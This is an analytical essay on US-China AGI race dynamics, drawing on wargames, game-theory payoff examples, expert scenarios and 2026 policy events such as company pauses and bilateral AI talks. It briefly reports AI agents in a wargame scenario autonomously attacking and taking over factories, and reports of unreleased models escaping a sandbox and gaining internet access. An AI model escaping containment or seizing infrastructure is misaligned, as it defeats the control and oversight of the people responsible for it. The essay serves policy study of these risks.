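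In every run, some players wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers quickly. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who had attacked, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. AGI Rideout also relies on resilience being useful regardless of who the attacker is.

A week later in the story, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown. All four groups now considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought a back channel to Beijing on this risk should be set up before any such crisis. They still didn't trust China, however, and wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the situation.

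The scenario does not show that a loss of control would unite the two countries, because it gives players a confirmed explanation within a week and no one plays a Chinese government that might suspect the United States of building the agents. In *AI 2027*, China suspects a trick when American diplomats truthfully warn it that its own AI is disloyal.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, describes ten exercises about AI-designed biological weapons. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and players prioritized resilience instead. This suggests that a halt negotiated after dangerous models have spread may not work, but it is less relevant to a treaty that limits chips before anyone has built such models.

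### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted almost 200 hours in total, and most had 8 to 12 players in four teams. The teams typically represented the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country.

In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can do almost anything, from poaching researchers to blockading Taiwan, and can keep some of its choices secret. The facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Research eventually leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions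 for victory, but some outcomes make everyone lose.

When all research is public, the companies almost always race. In most games governments back their companies, and in a large minority governments compete directly, often after nationalising a company. Companies close to the most advanced AI tend to leave safety until the very end or try to make governments pay for it. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quotes the game's developers as saying that companies emphasise safety to governments while "often deprioritizing it internally".

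A lead in research is not always enough to win. Late in the game, a team with more cyber power can steal the leader's work, and surprisingly often one side is ahead in AI while the other is ahead in hacking.

In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Fighting never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry. These attacks support the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, but not its hope that the threat of sabotage would deter the bid, since the leader had gone ahead anyway.

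Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could indicate how easy cheating would be under the agreed verification, then ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Hurried agreements near the end of a game often broke down into cyberattacks or war. Prospects were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

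Even after a successful treaty, players typically had to roll dice to find out whether the AI was safe, so good endings depended on luck in virtually all the games. If several teams finished on the last turn, each rolled separately, and one unsafe system was enough to prevent a good ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 64% with two teams and 51% with three.

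### Whether beliefs or incentives made players race

A team that promises restraint and then cheats in secret may have cheated only because it expected the others to. In that case the team is in an assurance game, even though its behavior looks like that of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Facilitators could find out by asking each team that cheated whether it would have complied if it had been certain the others would.

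The dice rule ought to make racing less attractive than it is in the RAND model, because a second system adds to the danger. In the Norland example, winning is worth 10, losing −6, a catastrophe −40 and nobody building the system 0. If each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, a team whose rival is about to deploy can expect −16.2 by holding back and −19.4 by deploying too. If the rival holds back, the team can expect 0 by holding back and −5 by deploying, so holding back is better in both cases. A team that raced under these conditions must have thought the risk was lower, cared more about winning or not calculated the expected payoffs.

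RAND's results suggest that beliefs matter a great deal. In Two Moonshots, players had the same information and served the same country, but their advice differed depending on how they saw the risks and rewards. Their roles may explain part of the difference, since a player representing the Pentagon is supposed to think about military threats.

Intelligence Rising points more towards incentives than ignorance of the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, and five took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, where many people work on AI risk. If knowing about the danger were enough to prevent a race, these groups should have been unusually good at avoiding one. They may also have raced because the rules gave each team something to win, and people will do things to win a game that they would not do in reality.

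The two sets of results are compatible. A government's beliefs largely determine whether it wants a deal, while incentives and the quality of verification determine whether it dares to keep one. RAND's players only had to decide whether they wanted a deal, because no rival could cheat them.

### How much the wargames can prove

The RAND format's biggest weakness for questions about a race is that it has no Chinese team, so the script decides what China does. Players never see Beijing refuse an entente they recommend or retaliate when they recommend obstructing its AI. Intelligence Rising does have a Chinese team, but of the 35 games with a recorded location, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Another eight games were fully remote. The Chinese team's choices may therefore reflect what outsiders expect Beijing to do more than what it would do.

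RAND's players were also less senior than the roles they played. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as Cabinet members. They responded to a crisis in which criminals exploited an AI model, so the sessions can't show whether Europeans would respond differently to a Chinese lead.

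With so few groups, even unanimous results are uncertain. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the AI agents. If only 47% of similar groups would want this, all four would still want it about one time in 20. The groups also weren't a random sample, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Some apparent findings reflect the designers' choices. In Intelligence Rising, China nationalises companies more easily than the United States does, partly because the facilitator makes the American team overcome opposition in Congress or the courts. The designers also set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Both choices are reasonable, but the results aren't independent evidence for the assumptions behind them. A more interesting result is that players on the Chinese government and company teams usually sat together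 and planned as one, although nobody had told them to. RAND's designers also influence the results, because the fictional staff supply the options that players discuss.

The frequencies in Intelligence Rising are rough, since they rely partly on memory. The three facilitators completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game and write the paper.

A wargame's artificial ending may also encourage cheating. Players know which round is the last, and in the repeated version of the RAND model, that knowledge makes restraint collapse. Real governments wouldn't know which month was the last, but they might behave the same way if they thought AGI was about to arrive.

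Wargame players don't risk losing a real election, company or city. That could make them more reckless than actual leaders, but it could also make them more generous, because they lose nothing by giving up an American lead.

Better experiments could remove some of these doubts. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could test the role of beliefs in Two Moonshots by telling a random half of the groups that rivals would soon catch up with the first country to reach AGI, and telling the other half that they wouldn't. If the groups' advice differed, those beliefs would be a likely cause. Adding a Chinese team would show whether players who wanted a deal could get one.

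## How the game changes as AGI gets closer

In Two Moonshots, an American company's claim to have reached AGI forces the president's advisers to decide again. Two works from mid-2026 study how the choices change as AGI gets closer. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* divides the rivalry into phases, while Root's paper for RAND starts with a simple game and adds complications.

### The four phases

In the CNAS report, Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what Washington and Beijing could do. He doesn't predict when it will arrive. The phases in the table are his, while the choices and games are an interpretation.

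| Phase | What each state can still choose | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Both can race or restrain | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game, depending on the shared danger |
| One state is on the cusp of AGI | The leader can finish, pause or bargain; the laggard can accept, steal or attack | Chicken, played in turns |
| One state has AGI | The leader decides how to use it and whether to share it; the laggard can copy it, attack or accept terms | Bargaining between unequal states |
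| Both states have AGI | Both decide how far to develop and deploy it, and who else may have it | Repeated prisoner's dilemma or assurance game |

Stokes isn't sure how well the opening phase describes China. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but Chinese developers don't organise their work around it as Silicon Valley does, and they may never. Washington may therefore be racing a country that mainly wants useful AI for its existing industries. Such a country might welcome mutual restraint, but it could also fall far behind without having tried to win.

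Once one state is about to reach AGI, the laggard is unlikely to win by working faster. Stokes writes that the laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He also discusses bombing data centres, and the French Developpez.com article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him as calling this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

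The payoffs from the MAIM example show how a government might choose between these options. This time the United States is behind. It would lose 20 if China became dominant, 50 if there were a war, and 1 if its attack succeeded and China did not respond. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance of starting a war and, if it doesn't start one, a 50% chance of working. A missile strike has a 50% chance of starting a war and, if it doesn't, a 95% chance of working. If an attack fails without starting a war, China becomes dominant.

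| US response | If Chinese dominance costs 20 | If it costs 50, as much as war |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Cyberattack | −14.5 | −28.0 |
| Missile strike | −26.0 | −26.7 |

The missile strike is the best choice only if Chinese dominance would mean a loss of more than about 47, which is nearly as bad as war. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for the strike, the most extreme option he wants Washington to study.

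Threats of retaliation weaken it further. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, replied that China would answer strikes on its data centres by firing missiles at the American homeland, the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. A player in a game of chicken makes threats like this to get the other side to give way. But Hu is a commentator, so his reply is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

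Once one state has AGI, the most important question is how long it will be the only one. If the leader needs three years to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and the laggard can copy the system in one, the laggard has little reason to risk a war. If the leader needs only six months, the laggard faces much the same decision as it did when the leader was on the cusp of AGI, except that the leader can now use AGI to defend itself.

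When both states have AGI, each can again respond to the other's actions, so repeated play could support restraint. They would also share an interest in keeping AGI from terrorists and other dangerous users. But they could start the sequence again by racing to superintelligence.

### Root's sequence of games

Root begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs could make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes. Each of these makes competition more intense and the rivalry less stable. The fourth and last addition is a danger to both countries that accumulates over time, and it is the only one that could lead them to cooperate.

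An example with invented numbers shows how these additions could work. Growth is worth 10 to each state if both cooperate and 4 if both use sabotage. If only one state uses sabotage, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Wonder weapons also give that state a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth 30 to it and −30 to its victim.

| Version | Sabotage alone | Both cooperate | Both sabotage | Cooperate alone | Game |
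|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth only | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With wonder weapons | 18 | 10 | 4 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With wonder weapons and a shared danger | 8 | 10 | −6 | −14 | Assurance game |

Wonder weapons raise the gain from betraying a cooperative partner from 2 to 8, and they also increase the loss from being betrayed. The type of game here stays the same, but greed and fear both become stronger motives for sabotage.

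Root's result on repetition is surprising because Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play could sustain restraint. Their result depends on cheaters being punished later. If the states in the example use the same grim trigger, with permanent sabotage as the punishment, then with growth alone cooperation requires at least a 25% chance of another round. With wonder weapons, it requires at least a 57% chance.

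A breakthrough may also protect the cheater from punishment. If the weapon gave its owner more than 34 in every later round, no chance of another round would be high enough to deter sabotage, and a higher chance would make sabotage more attractive. Repetition therefore helps when the winner of one round can lose a later one, but it can encourage sabotage when an early win is permanent.

When pre-emptive strikes are possible, fear of attack can reinforce itself, because each state has more reason to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to. Suppose striking first is worth −5 to a state, being struck is worth −20, and peace with cooperation is worth 10. The state should then strike once it is more than 50% sure that its rival is about to. If mutual sabotage has already reduced the value of peace to 4, the threshold falls to 38%, so hostility that began over economic growth can make a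 war easier to start.

The shared danger in Root's final model includes misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Suppose sabotage starts a race that lasts five rounds, and each round carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose 100. The expected loss from one round is only 2, which is less than the gain of 8 from sabotage. Over five rounds the risk reaches about 10%, which is enough to produce the assurance game in the table, but each state should still cooperate only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. If the total risk were 20%, each state would need to be only 40% sure.

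Root's additions need not come in order, because governments could face the danger of losing control before anyone had a wonder weapon. The order matters a great deal. Two states might cooperate before either is tempted to strike if the shared danger becomes obvious early, but they may be too suspicious to reach the 80% if it becomes obvious only after years of sabotage. The cooperation Root has in mind also supports nonproliferation, and two states could agree to keep AGI from everyone else while continuing to compete with each other.

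### Which period is the most dangerous

The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains conflicting views about when the danger is greatest. Sarah Kreps thinks it is the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, which she compares with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. She would shorten this period by developing AGI faster, with enough openness for governments to follow test results and the scale of training.

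Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars. A government could use it to estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect both economies. If rival governments' systems made similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He writes that outside testers typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

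Part of this disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Suppose uncertainty creates a 1% chance of war each year. Cutting the wait from 20 years to 10 would lower the total risk from 18% to just under 10%, which might justify some extra danger from haste. Cutting it from two years to one would lower the risk by only one percentage point. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is much closer to Brundage's, which weakens Kreps's argument for going faster.

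Haste could also increase the uncertainty that Kreps wants to end. If rivals hid more of their work and the yearly risk of war doubled from 1% to 2%, ten years would be about as dangerous as the original 20. Kreps recognises that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress is at a disadvantage if its rival doesn't. She suggests small, verifiable steps and argues that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. Her proposal is reasonable, but the same steps could reduce uncertainty without any acceleration.

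A gap also separates the uncertain period from the stable world Kreps hopes for. If one state gets AGI first, its rival may know exactly what has happened and be more frightened than before.

Fearon is more worried about what happens once AGI is widely available. He expects individuals and small groups to use it to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or to turn people against each other on a huge scale. If he is right, the danger would continue after both states have AGI, even though the race to be first would be over. Mueller focuses on the risk that a rival attacks a project before it is finished. A state could discourage an attack by protecting its facilities, threatening retaliation or offering its rival inducements such as shared technology. It would need to start early, since a frightened rival may attack before receiving an offer.

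### Whether states could tell which stage they are in

A strategy that changes with the stage is useful only if governments can tell which stage they are in. Stokes warns that his four phases may blur together if AGI is "neither discrete nor observable". *Four Phases of AGI*, a forum post whose phases describe the technology rather than the rivalry, makes a similar point. It quotes someone who expects AGI in "−1 years", and notes that people use the term for systems that call for quite different strategies.

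Progress is also uneven. Brundage expected AI to surpass people in almost all coding and mathematics well before it could do most other computer work. A state could therefore be close to automating AI research while its systems still failed at ordinary office tasks. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots had similar difficulty judging the company's claim.

Stokes recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. At an event covered in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), he also said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

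The standard would have to be high. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China is on the cusp, and American intelligence would detect this 80% of the time but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when China was not. An alarm would then mean only a 30% chance that China was really on the cusp. In the MAIM example, a state that feared war more than domination needed to be about 79% sure before using sabotage. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for an alarm to provide that much confidence. This looks very difficult given AI Frontiers' objection that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress.

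A government can also be wrong about what its rival believes. Washington might offer mutual restraint because it thinks both countries are years from AGI. Beijing may treat the offer as a chance to finish if it thinks it is about to succeed, or as a trick if it thinks the Americans are. Mazarr sees a threat to stability if either country merely thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence.

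RAND's report on the prisoner's dilemma concludes that states will keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that both governments know something, know that the other knows it, and so on. To wait until AGI is close and then stop together, they would also need common knowledge of how close it is. A limit on something countable, such as the size of training runs, needs much less agreement about that.

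### Eight possible endings

For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts and developed eight scenarios of where the world might end up. They chose the scenarios for their importance rather than their likelihood. The scenarios vary by how many actors are developing AGI and who gains power from it.

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
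|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading actor** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny the other chips and research, but both develop AGI of roughly equal capability. They use it in drones, submarines and cyberattacks, and compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. This fits the phase in which both states have AGI, but Pavel and colleagues don't explain how the two countries got through the period when one of them was slightly ahead. If Stokes is right about the temptations states face when AGI is close, that period could have ended in war.

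Scenarios in which both the United States and China have AGI differ in whether the two are equals and whether anyone else has caught up. In the scenario led by democracies, China also develops AGI but falls behind because the United States and its allies restrict its supplies and adopt AI faster. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap enough that companies, criminals and small states have it too, which makes the cost of building AGI as important as who builds it first.

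The Corked Bottle starts with an AI accident, such as severe damage to infrastructure, which leads to a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China both sign, then secretly continue AI development at a slower pace. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. The label fits because each country hopes to gain an advantage by cheating, but patchy inspections could produce the same behaviour in an assurance game, since each country would suspect the other of cheating.

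The treaty is possible only because the accident happens while AGI is still too expensive for most others to build, so governments can still restrict it. Pavel and colleagues state this as an assumption. A plan that relied on such a warning would also need to include what governments should do if the first serious accident came too late.

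## Whether governments and companies have acted as the scenarios expected

Several scenarios give dates for their early steps, and some of those dates have passed. In *AI 2027*, China begins to centralise its AI research in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner expected an American national project to start between late 2026 and 2028. The verified slowdown in *AI 2040* doesn't begin until 2029. As of early December 2026, only some of the early steps can therefore be compared with what has happened.

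### China's approach to AGI

Published accounts of Chinese AI describe a much less centralized effort than the state-run project in *AI 2027*. Brookings describes separate companies competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. These companies talk less about AGI than American ones do, though DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu are exceptions. The Wire China concludes that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI.

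The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces official support for AGI from local programmes that began in 2020 to targets in the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025. In this account, Beijing thinks that building the most advanced AI and spreading AI through the economy reinforce each other, so an emphasis on adoption doesn't show a lack of interest in AGI. That is a fair point, but setting a target commits Beijing to much less than a crash programme would.

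CNAS interprets what is happening in China through four "lenses" and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of all four, partly because China has many decision-makers. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, addresses separately whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the top labs think it is imminent, and whether investors are paying for it. The believer points out that in 2017 the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030. The sceptic replies that Beijing's priorities at the time were narrower uses of AI, such as facial recognition and autonomous driving.

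Chip purchases are another clue to how soon China's government expects AGI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best AI chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected AGI within a year or two would have good reason to buy every chip it could, while one preparing for a longer contest might prefer to build up its own industry. But Bessent was defending American policy, and smuggled chips may have reduced the demand for legal ones.

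*AI 2027* was more accurate about the gap between the two countries, which it put at six months in mid-2026. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

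These comparisons mostly cover released models. American companies also have unreleased ones, so their real lead may be larger.

China has therefore stayed fairly close behind the United States without the centralisation that *AI 2027* expected. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at only two to three months. It argues that AI has no clear finish line and that competitors will be able to copy each advance. If Beijing agrees, it has less reason to fear coming second and less to gain from a crash programme. That would change if it expected an intelligence explosion, in which a three-month lag could be decisive.

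*AI 2027* may also be right about centralisation but wrong about the date. In the scenario, the Chinese project becomes a serious competitor through the theft of an American model, which doesn't happen until February 2027.

### State control of American AI

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would step in after a shock. In June 2026 it did step in, but to control who could use new models rather than to build them.

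An executive order that month created a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities and a framework for companies to share their most advanced models with the government. According to Just Security, the order describes both arrangements as voluntary and states that it doesn't create a licensing system. A compulsory system would need legal authority that the order doesn't invoke.

The administration was much more forceful in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. PYMNTS reported that the administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, criticised the process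 as "opaque, almost vibes-based".

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the administration's new system for AI models as licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Companies cannot easily check the rules because the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

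The government's next steps were softer. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

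The current arrangements are still far from a national project. Aschenbrenner imagined the leading labs merging and moving their researchers to a secure site. The government now has a say over the release of some models, but companies still own them, decide what to train and pay for the training. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, by Brookings' count. That is more than 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Companies with that much capital have little need for government funding, so the government would probably have to force them to merge.

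The events of June support the first part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* points out that the administration had promised to get out of the industry's way but intervened in one company after another. However, the administration let Anthropic's models return in less than three weeks and didn't use the scare to take over any company's research. The period in which Aschenbrenner expected a government project has only just begun, so the lack of one so far doesn't mean his prediction has failed.

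Control over releases could also make it harder for Beijing to judge how close the United States is to AGI. The strongest models might stay inside American labs for longer, and a company that cannot sell a model may still be able to use it for its own AI research.

### Pauses by AI companies

In 2026, two leading companies paused some of their work, with much less drama than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

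OpenAI acted first, pausing some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test models, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the longer list of safeguards that followed.

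Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

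The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can apply what it learns to the delayed model.

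Lifland expects more from another measure, a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland's forecasting model predicts that keeping this up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasting model predicts would cause a delay of about two months. Both figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the two-month figure assumes that from January 2027 the rule applies to every small improvement in a model.

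The pauses show that competition doesn't force companies to work at full speed all the time, but they don't show that a company would give up a race. In RAND's model, suppose a short delay lowers a company's chance of winning from 50% to 49.9%, and winning is worth 80 more than losing. The delay then lowers the company's expected payoff by 0.08. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the company would accept the delay if it reduced its own expected loss from theft or accidents by slightly more than that. Holding back completely would lower its expected payoff by 16 in the same example.

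Anthropic may have given up more than the delay alone suggests. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

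Amodei's reasons fit deadlock, which is the game in the Norland example when both players think the risk is low. He does favour a slower pace for everyone, including through safety talks with China, but he would keep export controls during the talks.

Lifland's proposal is closer to the opening move of an assurance game. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. A delay of two to three days is too short to test whether China would respond to such a pause.

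### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI more than the race scenarios suggest. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, CNAS reports.

In September the United States and China put two commitments in writing. A White House fact sheet announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both commitments. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called China's one-page statement light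 on details.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English report uses "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter for a treaty that limited only one of the two.

Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement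 would work.

| Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | In writing since September |
| Channel for reporting incidents | In writing since September, without published rules for its use |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Announced by Bessent, with no written text |
| Sharing of methods for testing models | Expected by Bessent before the November summit |
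| Limits on training or compute, inspections, penalties | Not among the announced terms |

The last row contains almost everything that would make an agreement work in a prisoner's dilemma. The written commitments resemble the first steps that MIRI recommends, such as hotlines. They also came sooner than in *AI 2040*, where little happens between the two countries before 2029.

A hotline helps both sides in every game, even deadlock, because two states that want to race still don't want to start a war by mistake. Bessent made a similar distinction when he told CNBC that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

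The leaders' public positions were further apart. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the country that is behind wants a pause and the leading country refuses. In the Norland example, the weaker country preferred a mutual pause at any level of risk because it expected to lose, so Xi's call for coordination doesn't show that he is more worried about AI than Trump is.

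The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### Why matching the early steps proves little

Different scenarios often begin the same way. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event until the vote in autumn 2027, so even if all those events came true, they would not show which ending was more likely. Talks between Washington and Beijing are consistent with both a path to a treaty and a race in which diplomacy fails.

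Suppose someone gives a verified US-China slowdown a 15% chance, the top of *AI 2040*'s range for Plan A. Suppose also that a hotline is 90% likely if the two countries are heading for such a deal and 60% likely if they aren't. A hotline should then raise the estimate from 15% to only 21%. Mutual inspections of data centres would be much stronger evidence. If they were 60% likely on the way to a deal and 2% likely otherwise, they would raise the estimate from 15% to 84%.

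The early steps also require smaller sacrifices than the later ones. A government can open a hotline without giving up any AI capability, but it would lose some by dismantling a data centre. A company that accepts an 11-day pause when its rivals are months from a decisive lead might refuse one when they are weeks away. The pressure to cheat or attack should be greatest when one state is about to reach AGI, and neither government has yet knowingly faced that situation.

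A scenario's technical and political forecasts can be wrong independently of each other. Anthropic's AI research seems to be ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*, but the Chinese centralisation the scenario describes has not become visible. Fast technical progress makes the scenario's later stages more urgent to think about, but doesn't make the scenario's account of Chinese or American leaders more accurate.

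A competent government would hide a crash programme or an act of sabotage, so the lack of public reports is weaker evidence against these than against a treaty or a company merger.

### Telling an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma

Observers can tell the two games apart only if they see how a state behaves when it has good evidence that its rival is holding back.

| Situation | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
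|---|---|---|
| The rival has verifiably stopped | The state stops too | The state keeps racing |
| A deal has reliable inspections but no penalties | The state keeps the deal | The state signs, then cheats |
| A deal has reliable inspections and heavy penalties | The state keeps the deal | The state keeps the deal |

As the last row shows, a successful treaty wouldn't settle the question, because if both countries complied under threat of severe penalties, no one could tell whether they would have complied without it. None of the three situations has yet arisen between the United States and China.

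The reasons leaders give for refusing limits offer a little evidence about which game they think they are playing. If inspectors proved that China had stopped, that would answer the objection that China would cheat, but not the objection that the United States would lose its lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. That sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock than an assurance game, though a president may say such things to please voters or strengthen his position in negotiations. His openness to some guardrails in November could reflect a change of mind, or just that these guardrails required little sacrifice.

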